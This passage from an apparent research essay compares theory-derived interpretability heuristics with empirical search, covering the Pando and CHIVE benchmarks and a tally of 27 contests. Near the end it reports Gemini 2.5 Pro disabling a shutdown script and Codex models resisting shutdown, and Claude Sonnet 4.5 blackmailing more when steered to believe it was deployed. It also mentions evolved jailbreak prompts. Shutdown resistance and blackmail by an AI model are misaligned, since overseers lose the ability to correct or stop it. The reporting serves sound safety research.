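The explanation's value is measured by the difference in accuracy between the two guesses. Two large studies from 2026 evaluate interpretability tools in the same way, with language models making the guesses.

### Pando's planted rules

For the benchmark *Pando*, released in April 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University finetuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow rules. Each copy gives a yes-or-no answer about a case with ten fields, such as whether to buy a car given its brand, price and fuel economy. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields.

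The team trained a third of the models to explain their true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a false explanation based on fields that the true rule ignores. This design addresses what the team calls the elicitation confounder. If a model would reveal its rule when asked, a tool that helps an auditor find the rule may be no more useful than asking the model.

The team proves a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the answers the predictor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

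$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the answer to someone who already has everything else. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't help, however accurately it describes the model. The lower limit holds because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool, but one can still distract a real predictor.

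In the experiments, the predictor received ten of a model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The gradient tool measures how sensitive the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits is to each part of the input. The logit lens shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at an earlier layer, and circuit tracing maps how features influence one another and the output. The team also got explanations without any tool by starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then letting it continue.

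| Evidence added to the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

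When the models' explanations were faithful, asking for them predicted behaviour better than any internal tool. When the explanations were unfaithful, the two gradient-based methods improved prediction by roughly three to five points, and the other tools gave no reliable improvement. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the ranking of the weaker tools means little.

A baseline that doesn't look inside the models makes even the successful tools less impressive. A simple program sampled 200,000 decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten known answers, and let the rest vote. It scored 77.1% with no explanation, 76.3% with faithful explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones. It beat plain gradients in the last two conditions and nearly matched relevance patching in the misleading one. The program had an advantage because it searched only decision trees, while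 the team didn't tell GPT-5.1 that the rule was one. An auditor who knows what kind of rule to expect can therefore get much of the benefit of looking inside the model by searching over rules instead.

In the condition without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%, but raised accuracy by less than five points. Knowing that a model uses price doesn't reveal the price at which its answer changes. For rules with four fields, no method in the table exceeded 61% accuracy. Relevance patching helped most when evidence was scarce, leading by about ten points when the predictor had three answers instead of ten.

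### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed relevance patching to improve on attribution patching, the gradient estimate used by EAP. It keeps the same formula but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient $\rho$. The estimated effect of patching component $n$ is

$$\hat{c}(n) = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^\top \rho_n.$$

The coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer so that the total stays the same. Ordinary gradients don't preserve the total when a layer is non-linear.

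The gradient and relevance patching give different predictions for GELU, a function that many MLP blocks apply to their internal values. GELU computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x = -0.75$, the output is −0.17 and the slope is almost exactly zero. Replacing $x$ with 0 would raise the output by 0.17, but the gradient predicts almost no change. Relevance patching treats $\Phi(-0.75) = 0.227$ as a constant and predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. This prediction is exact because the new value is zero. For other values it is an approximation.

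Similar rules hold attention weights and normalisation factors constant. When a layer multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, another rule halves the result to avoid counting the input's contribution twice.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on the indirect-object task in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its correlation with the true patching effects was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Relevance patching needs no more passes through the model than attribution patching does. Pando has no second prompt to patch from, so its team used the modified backward pass to score the words of the input and added up the scores for each field.

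Relevance patching is a theory-derived heuristic, but its theory is about the arithmetic of the layers. Like the diagnosis of dilution in attention probes, it doesn't require a hypothesis about which concepts the model represents.

### Why gradients followed the decision

Pando explains the results by distinguishing what a model represents about its task from what it uses to decide. It measures how much of the variation in each tool's scores is explained by which field is being scored, and how much more is explained by whether that field is in the rule.

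| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents, most active | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

An SAE latent for BMWs is active when the prompt mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the model's decision. A gradient traces the yes-or-no decision back to the words that influence it. One model answered yes only for used cars. Relevance patching correctly ranked the car's condition first, though only slightly ahead of its price. The SAE summary for the same input included latents labelled as structured data in code and as artistic or cultural expressions.

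This explanation fits the results, but the analysis covers only five fields in the car task. It also scored SAEs by whether their latents' labels mentioned a field, so bad labels would count against them even if the latents contained the information. The finetuning could also have made the SAEs, which were trained on the original Gemma, less suitable. The team mixed general text into the finetuning to reduce this problem, but the SAEs still didn't help.

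### Searching for a better predictor

The team then asked Claude Code to improve the predictor. It tried 78 variants on car-purchase models without explanations, which took about 25.5 hours and cost about $600. The team tested the final version on the other two scenarios and on models with misleading explanations.

| Test | Gradients | Relevance patching | Final agent | Recovered share of relevance patching |
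|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car purchase, used in the search | 76.8% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 0.66 |
| Other scenarios | 78.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 0.36 |
| Misleading explanations | 77.6% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 0.58 |

On car purchases, replacing gradients with relevance patching, the better-derived method, added 3.9 points, and the search added another 2.0. On the other scenarios, relevance patching added 0.8 points and the search added 1.4. The margins of error are between two and four points, so it is uncertain which change helped more in either case.

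The final agent is a hybrid. It began with plain gradients and the models' own explanations, and its first improvement, five minutes into the run, was adopting relevance patching. Later gains came from using the evidence better. The agent added a program that proposed simple rules for the highest-scoring fields, told GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every example, and showed it only the top four fields. It also tried SAE latents, attention weights and probes but discarded them all, and the search found no new source of information about the model's decisions.

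It wasn't entirely autonomous either. After nearly four hours of small changes, the researchers told Claude Code to be more radical, and the rule-proposing program followed. Claude Code did discover on its own that its quick tests were unreliable. The same code had scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on another, so it began testing on 40 models instead of four.

### CHIVE's natural behaviours

Pando's rules are artificial, and a tool might do better on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They used CHIVE, an automated system that finds odd behaviour and investigates its causes.

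CHIVE starts with prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 answers to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 experiments to find out what causes it. After each edit, CHIVE collects another 30 answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judging step checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

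In one case, Gemma-3-27B described `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named `max` and `min`. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, so the model had evidently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims are hard to rule out because each is based on a hypothesis the investigator thought plausible.

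A second language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could read the original conversation and, in some conditions, call one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation; and an SAE, which lists the active latents with their labels. The researchers excluded steering and activation patching because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the second model was supposed to predict.

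| AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with or without visible reasoning, or on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims before quality filtering. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens made no real difference. Claude Fable 5 optimised each tool's prompts and settings overnight and found no improvement, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results.

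### Topics without causes

The tools did influence the predictor, sometimes usefully. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Using only the transcript, the predictor estimated a 0.25 probability that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the fragment alone. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. With this evidence, the predictor correctly raised its estimate to 0.72.

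In another case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user had named no channel. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder described the name as an example of one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing it eliminated the behaviour.

To see how common such problems were, Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's output for 479 true claims. The output explicitly linked the edited feature to the behaviour in only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUC by just 0.001, because the transcript already contained most of the same information.

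When no cause was stated, the predictor tended to conclude that an edit wouldn't matter. Access to the autoencoder mostly made Opus more sceptical, lowering its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raising it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

This resembles Pando's explanation of why SAEs and the logit lens failed, which is that they show what the model represents but not what determines its answer. CHIVE didn't test gradients or relevance patching, the only internal methods that helped in Pando. These methods estimate what an intervention would do without changing the model, so it is debatable whether they would fit CHIVE's rules. They would still be worth testing on the same claims.

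Earlier studies had found that tools like these helped auditors investigate finetuned models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finetuning a model to hide a secret word, for instance, makes that word active even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so nothing stands out. This could also explain why SAEs failed in Pando, where the models were finetuned but every field in the hidden rule appeared in the input.

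*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that tools for describing activations in words can outperform a reader of the transcript only if the activations contain relevant information that the transcript lacks. The paper cites evidence that the transcript alone was enough to solve earlier benchmarks for such tools.

### Cases without a checkable answer

CHIVE's questions don't require an interpretability tool, because anyone who can run the model can test a prompt edit directly. Developers use these tools when they have no such check, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. In their summary for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues describe CHIVE as a proxy for these cases. Most of its behaviours are also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model may represent what it is doing more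 clearly when it writes code to fool a grader.

Marks, who supervised the project, called CHIVE a fair test and lowered his opinion of the tools because of it. But in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he says he expected the tools to be most useful in other settings. He is more hopeful about cases where researchers can't build a realistic alternative prompt, or can't recognise a subtle flaw that the model has detected.

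These limits on the result are reasonable, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on activation readings should count only as suggestive, which also limits how far such readings can support a claim to understand a model. They add that most of Anthropic's published case studies don't show what a reader could have inferred from the transcript alone. The result matters less for the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the auditors changed the activations and measured the effects.

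The tools might still be useful for suggesting hypotheses that nobody would otherwise consider. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. One of the four was planning in rhyming poetry, which researchers had already reported using another method, so the models may have known about it. Even so, the test suggests that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them.

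In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use activations from several layers and positions and reduce the number of false claims. Their changes improved results on tasks such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model, although long training worsened performance on some tasks. CHIVE would be a good test of whether the new versions can give a predictor information that the transcript doesn't.

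### Training on the experiments

Karvonen and colleagues had more success using CHIVE's experiments as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, using about 37,000 and 40,000 claims respectively. On new claims, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Qwen3.5-397B produced its training data by investigating itself, so its improvement didn't depend on a stronger investigator.

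The training also helped on a task it hadn't covered, in which a user reveals an opinion before asking for a moral judgement. The models had to predict whether removing the opinion would change the answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. Afterwards it predicted one in 82% of the cases where the answer would change and in 9% of those where it wouldn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus.

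These gains seem to come from general patterns the models learned from thousands of measured outcomes, not from special access to their own workings. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse experiment gave the same result. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they misled strong predictors, though they helped weak ones.

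## How often theory won, and how far the count can be trusted

The table below lists the main contests from the case sections, one row for each pairing of a theory-derived rule and a rival. In the third column, "search" means someone tried many options or ran an optimiser, and "baseline" means a simple alternative. A win for a baseline counts as a win for search. The dagger marks rules that work out how a choice would change the output of a network, layer or probe.

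| Decision | Theory's proposal | Rival | Rule fixed beforehand | Outcome | Cost of theory's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for 113 tasks | A few SAE latents | Search: five kinds of classifier | Yes | Search | Higher |
| Probe for harmful requests | A few SAE latents | Baseline: linear probe | Yes | Search | Higher |
| Probe for very long texts | Highest window average† | Search: 2,500 programs | Partly | Tie | Far lower |
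| Steering towards a concept | SAE latent with a matching label | Search: fitted direction | Yes | Search | Higher |
| Steering towards a concept | Difference-in-means | Search: fitted direction | Yes | Search | Lower |
| Steering towards a forum topic | SAE latent matched to posts | Baseline: prompt | Partly | Search | Higher |
| Steering strength for each token | Act where a prompt acts | Search: fitted constant strength | Unclear | Hybrid | Similar |
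| Layer for editing a fact | Largest tracing effect | Search: best fixed layer of nine | Yes | Search | Higher |
| Layer for steering, tuned strength | Three most separable layers | Search: 22 layers | Yes | Hybrid | 15 runs against 110 |
| Layers for steering, fixed strength | Most separable layers | Baseline: random middle layers | Yes | Tie | Slightly higher |
| Layers for steering, fixed strength | Longest spanning tree | Search: trained layer selector | Partly | Search | About half |
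| Weights in small networks | Curvature† | Baseline: smallest weights | Yes | Theory | Higher |
| Weights in language models | Effect on a layer's output† | Baseline: smallest weights | Partly | Theory | Higher |
| Weights in language models | Wanda's score† | Search: one evolved formula | Partly | Theory | Seconds against up to 30 hours |
| Weights in language models | Wanda's score† | Search: a formula for each model | Partly | Search | Seconds against 1–2.5 hours |
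| Share of weights to cut per layer | Wanda with equal shares† | Search: shares found by trial, with Wanda inside layers | Partly | Hybrid | Lower |
| Weights to cut before training | SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow† | Baseline: random weights, same layer shares | Yes | Tie | Higher |
| Tokens to keep in the cache | The first few tokens† | Baseline: recent tokens only | Unclear | Theory | Same |
| Heads that keep a full cache | Attention profiles | Search: optimiser guided by theory | Yes | Hybrid | Lower |
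| Circuits of a given size | Hand-built circuits | Search: automatic methods | Partly | Tie | Much more labour |
| Edges in a circuit | Gradient estimate† | Search: test every edge | Yes | Theory | 17 passes against up to 32,000 |
| Edges in a circuit | Similarity between vectors | Search: learned mask | Yes | Search | Lower |
| Location of a variable | SAE latents | Search: fitted directions for a variable that theory names | Yes | Hybrid | Higher |
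| Predicting planted rules | Relevance patching† | Baseline: known answers only | Yes | Theory | Slightly higher |
| Predicting planted rules | Relevance patching† | Search: 78 agent variants | Yes | Tie | Far lower |
| Predicting planted rules | SAEs, logit lens, circuit tracing | Baseline: known answers only | Yes | Tie | Higher |
| Predicting natural behaviour | Tools that read activations | Baseline: transcript only | Yes | Tie | Higher |

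The table leaves out comparisons between two theories, small side comparisons, and cases where only theory or only empirical search was tested. It excludes the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the audit's steering vector was not compared with an alternative. It excludes the attention gate because nobody had derived a favourite before the comparison that produced it. Adding these two cases would give theory and empirical search one more win each.

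Theory won six of the 27 contests and search won nine. The totals depend heavily on how we count.

| Way of counting | Theory | Hybrid | Tie | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contests | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| Hybrids go to theory | 11 | – | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| Hybrids go to search | 6 | – | 7 | 14 | 27 |
| Only contests with a real search | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Only rules wholly fixed beforehand | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
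| Without the SAE contests | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Four of theory's six wins came against a simple baseline. Against a real search, theory won two of 17 comparisons, and only one of those wins, the gradient estimate for circuit edges, used a rule fixed entirely in advance. However, seven rows test versions of one idea, that SAE latents are useful units, and account for four of search's nine wins. Without those rows, theory and search are about level.

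Some rows could also be scored differently. Wanda lost to the evolved formula in the paper that introduced the formula, but won in a later comparison with matched data. The search that found a formula for each model beat Wanda, but the published formulas don't seem to explain its margin. Several ties are losses for theory in practice, because a resource-intensive tool added nothing beyond what a transcript provided.

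These cases were selected because someone had published a comparison informative enough to describe, so six out of 27 is not an estimate of how often theory wins in interpretability. The cases are also not independent, because they share models, benchmarks and sometimes researchers.

### Biases in the published record

Failed heuristics probably go unpublished more often than successful ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature in early 2025, they knew of only two papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help on a practical task, one on geographic facts and one on removing knowledge about bioweapons. They also listed three successes, each a detailed study of a single example. In their own tests, SAEs failed to help under nearly every condition, so earlier failures were probably not rare. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can count the projects that researchers dropped.

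Publication incentives partly explain this. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a paper introducing a new method can be accepted without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". A heuristic can therefore be published without ever being compared with empirical search.

Surprising negative results attract more attention, which pushes the count the other way. Hase and colleagues put "surprising differences" in their title, and Wu and colleagues used theirs to announce that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs. A study confirming that a sensible rule works about as well as expected would have attracted less notice and might not have reached the table. Titles show only how researchers presented their findings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

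Researchers also tend to tune their own method harder than its rivals. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their SAE pipeline's settings by hand over several rounds, using one layer and seven of their 11 forums, but copied the LoRA score from AxBench. They kept a second layer and the other four forums out of the tuning. In AxBench itself, Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, but their version of a plain fitted vector averaged 0.026, against 0.543 for the method they were introducing. Heyman and Vandeputte later got a similar plain vector to match the new method. Both vectors belong to the search side, so the row's result doesn't change.

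In 10 of the 20 contests with a winner, the paper was introducing the method that won, so the people who ran the comparison had an interest in the result. Bias doesn't explain all of these wins, because people write papers about methods that work.

Automated search has a related problem, because an optimiser will exploit any flaw in the score. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreak prompts. In early runs, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing reply as a successful attack. The team then counted missing replies as failures, but a result that exploited a subtler flaw could be mistaken for a win.

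Finally, researchers sometimes retell a discovery as if the theory had come first. The attention sinks paper's abstract and introduction give different impressions of which came first. Model editing has a milder form of this problem. Hase and colleagues list many studies that located a concept, edited the model there, and took the edit's success as confirmation of the location. Many people read ROME's success the same way. Such an experiment doesn't show that stronger localisation predicts better edits, or that the location was necessary or the best place to edit.

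The count overstates theory's wins when failed heuristics go unpublished, or when discoveries made by search are later described as if they came from theory. It overstates search's wins when cases where search unexpectedly beat theory get more attention. Uneven tuning can bias the count either way, because researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. I don't think anyone can say whether the count favours theory or search overall.

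### Measuring influence instead of wins

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to measure the practical effect of this research. The team built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people in the field. They define interpretability and analysis broadly, including studies of a model's limitations as well as its internals.

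Mosbach and colleagues found that interpretability research had considerable influence. Other researchers cited it often, and more of its citations came from outside the subfield than from within it. The team also read the titles and abstracts of 456 outside papers that the database Semantic Scholar classed as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third proposed a new method. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that developers of the most influential models, methods and datasets acknowledge interpretability research, but that it does not drive their work.

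The survey results were similar. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but still possible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than people who didn't. About 31% of respondents considered it unimportant for engineering large language models, the lowest standing among the five areas in the survey.

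None of this measures how often theory beat search, because a method can be inspired by a finding and still lose to a sweep, or succeed for an unrelated reason. The conference papers also predate most of the work on SAEs. Orgad and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, read the 2024 results as showing mainly conceptual influence. They add that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer. The workshop's theme presumably attracted the more practical papers.

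Readers can't compute a rate from the existing surveys either. Zhang and colleagues catalogue over 200 papers by the part of the model they study, how they locate it and how they intervene, but not by whether the located part beat one found through search. They say localisation methods lack common benchmarks and standard protocols, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the best components to change. Many applications rely on a single localisation method. They propose comparing ways of locating and steering features on a small set of tasks in mathematics, safety and factual knowledge, each with a check for side effects. This comparison could show how often theory beats search if someone added a method that searches without localising first.

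### What the wins have in common

Theory should help most when each trial takes a lot of compute. The circuit edge comparison fits this, since testing every edge takes thousands of passes. The layer sweeps fit too, since search there takes so little compute that it is hard to beat. The attention gate fits less well, because Qwen's researchers found their design by comparing more than 30 variants, even though each trial meant training a large model. The search was worthwhile because a better architecture benefits every later model. Whether to search therefore depends on the value of the result as well as the compute each trial takes.

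A second possibility is that theory helps when labels are scarce. In *Pando*, relevance patching had its largest advantage when the predictor had seen only three answers. Pruning scores such as Wanda's need sample text but no labels. But SAE probes brought no average gain even with two labelled examples. Prior knowledge has more room to help when labels are scarce, but only if it is correct.

Whether theory or search wins depends more on whether the search gets feedback that points towards better options than on how many options there are. Size has some effect, since nobody can test billions of weights one at a time, while a few dozen layers are easy to sweep. But the space of steering directions is infinite, and gradient descent still beat both theory-derived rules there by a wide margin. In the cache contest, the space was tiny, with between zero and eight initial tokens to keep, yet theory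 won because few people would have thought to search it without the attention maps.

The fourth pattern has the strongest support. The rules marked with a dagger, which work out how a choice would affect an output, account for all six of theory's wins and only one of its nine losses.

| Kind of rule | Theory | Hybrid | Tie | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the effect on an output | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
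| Describes what the model represents, or where | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Wanda and the gradient estimate for circuits predict how a change will affect an output. Causal tracing and separability indicate where information is, but that isn't enough to tell where a change will work.

This clean split is suspect because the cases were sorted after the results were known, and a few rows could go either way. Some cases also don't fit. Causal tracing barely helped predict whether edits succeeded, even for Fact Forcing, the edit most like it. GraSP's score estimates an effect on training, yet reversing its ranking made no difference. SparseGPT's score approximates the damage to a layer more accurately than Wanda's, but without corrections it produced a slightly worse model. Estimating the right quantity seems very helpful but not sufficient, and a more accurate estimate of a proxy can work worse than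 a rough one.

### A study that would give a rate

An unbiased estimate of how often theory wins needs a defined population of heuristics. Researchers could start by sampling at random from the catalogue by Zhang and colleagues instead of picking famous cases. The catalogue contains only published ideas, so a second sample should come from teams that register each heuristic when they think of it. Every registered heuristic would count, including those the teams later abandon.

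A heuristic should be registered as a program that takes a model and some training examples and returns a ranked list of options, without access to their scores. The program must also specify the exact variant. *Pando* tested 18 variants of its predictors and reported the best from each family in its main results, which is reasonable when exploring but makes the choice of variant another search.

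The organisers would then run the program on models released after the registration date, and on tasks that neither side had seen. For each contest they would compare four ways of choosing:

- the heuristic's top option, with no trials;
- the best of its top $k$ options on validation data;
- the best of $k$ options drawn at random;
- the best option that a good optimiser finds in $k$ trials.

All but the first would use the same validation data, and fresh data would decide the result. Repeating this for several values of $k$ would show where search overtakes theory. The random arm matters more than it may seem. The chance that $k$ random draws from a large space include one of the best tenth of options is

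$$1 - 0.9^k,$$

which is 27% for three draws and 79% for fifteen. A heuristic that needs fifteen trials has to beat that.

Giving both sides the same number of trials doesn't guarantee equal effort, so each side should have a team that wants it to win. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly say that baselines deserve as much optimisation as the new method. The report of each contest should separately list the resources used in preparation, such as the compute for training an SAE. Testing a shuffled version of each heuristic, like those that revealed the flaw in the pruning scores, would show whether its ranking helped.

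The study would have to be much larger than the table above. If theory's true win rate $p$ were 25%, the 95% margin of error for $n$ independent contests would be about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or 16 percentage points for 27 contests and 6 points for 200. Contests that share a heuristic are not independent. With $m$ contests for each heuristic and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective number is $n/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$. Testing 20 heuristics on ten models each, with a correlation of 0.3, gives 200 contests but the information of only 54. The money would be better spent on more heuristics than on more models.

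Organisers with limited resources will prefer decisions whose options are quick to test, such as choosing a layer. This bias would be hard to remove, and it favours search, which is strongest on those decisions. To reduce it, organisers could reserve part of the sample for decisions whose options are slow to test, and there replace the full sweep with the best option that anyone finds within a large, fixed budget. The recovered share would then be an upper estimate, because an untested option might be better still.

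## What the record implies for research taste and claims of understanding

A study like that would take years, and researchers have to choose projects now. They rely on research taste, their judgement about which problems and methods to pursue before the results are in. They can't tell which project to choose from theory's six wins in 27 contests. But the record is relevant to a dispute about whether measurable tasks or curiosity should guide interpretability, and to what the makers of a successful tool can justifiably claim about a model.

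### Proxy tasks, time limits and simple methods

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now aimed to solve problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, called the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach.

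A pragmatic project starts from a "North Star", a goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can study future models yet, so the team chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. For this goal, the task might be to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being tested. A proxy is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

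The team learned this from its own work on SAEs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admits that he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more from probing, because they had made a prediction that could fail.

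The team still allows research driven by curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a task that confirms what they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the period once.

One such project compared a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. When the researchers gave the base model the word "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well too. They guessed that training had taught the reasoning model when to backtrack more than how to do it, and only then thought of a task to test this. They let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to trigger backtracking with a steering vector. This recovered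 a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team's other main rule, method minimalism, is to try simple methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop something more complicated only if those fail. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. Its instructions warned that the machine would shut down before it had finished, and it had access to the shutdown script. It sometimes disabled the script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

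This result fits the diagnosis but doesn't quite prove it, since a model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey an absolute instruction. The fix also doesn't always work, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

The contests between theory and search mostly favour method minimalism. Linear probes beat SAE probes, prompts beat SAE steering, and a transcript was as useful as tools that read activations. This support isn't independent, because Nanda worked on both of the main probing studies and those studies shaped his team's view. The contests also can't measure the value of open exploration, because each one needed a score to compare methods.

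### Exploring first and validating at the end

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic works in a different order, starting with an odd behaviour or a broad question and then trying features, probes, steering and edited prompts until they work out what is going on. According to the Google DeepMind team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

The steering work in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. The model blackmailed more. If they had instead set a numerical target and searched for the vector that caused the most misbehaviour, the result would no longer have measured how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. The narrower target of stopping the model from mentioning tests wouldn't have been enough, because many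 vectors did that without increasing blackmail.

Another project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The team worked for a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent the Assistant. This gave the team a task, which was to test whether holding activations high along this direction makes a model harder to jailbreak without reducing its abilities. Nanda's team accepts that the project might have failed if Lu had begun with a proxy task.

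Nanda and his colleagues attribute Lindsey's success to good research taste and to early access to new models and private training data. They don't expect most readers to have these advantages. Two successes also aren't enough to tell how often the approach works if we don't know how many explorations led nowhere.

### Newton, Darwin and the two-week limit

In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important science. He argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the biggest breakthroughs will change the world. Newton and Darwin, for example, couldn't have predicted the effects of their theories of mechanics and evolution, especially before they had worked them out. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work can reduce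 the risks from AI should generally prefer it. Ngo later explained that he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise in advance.

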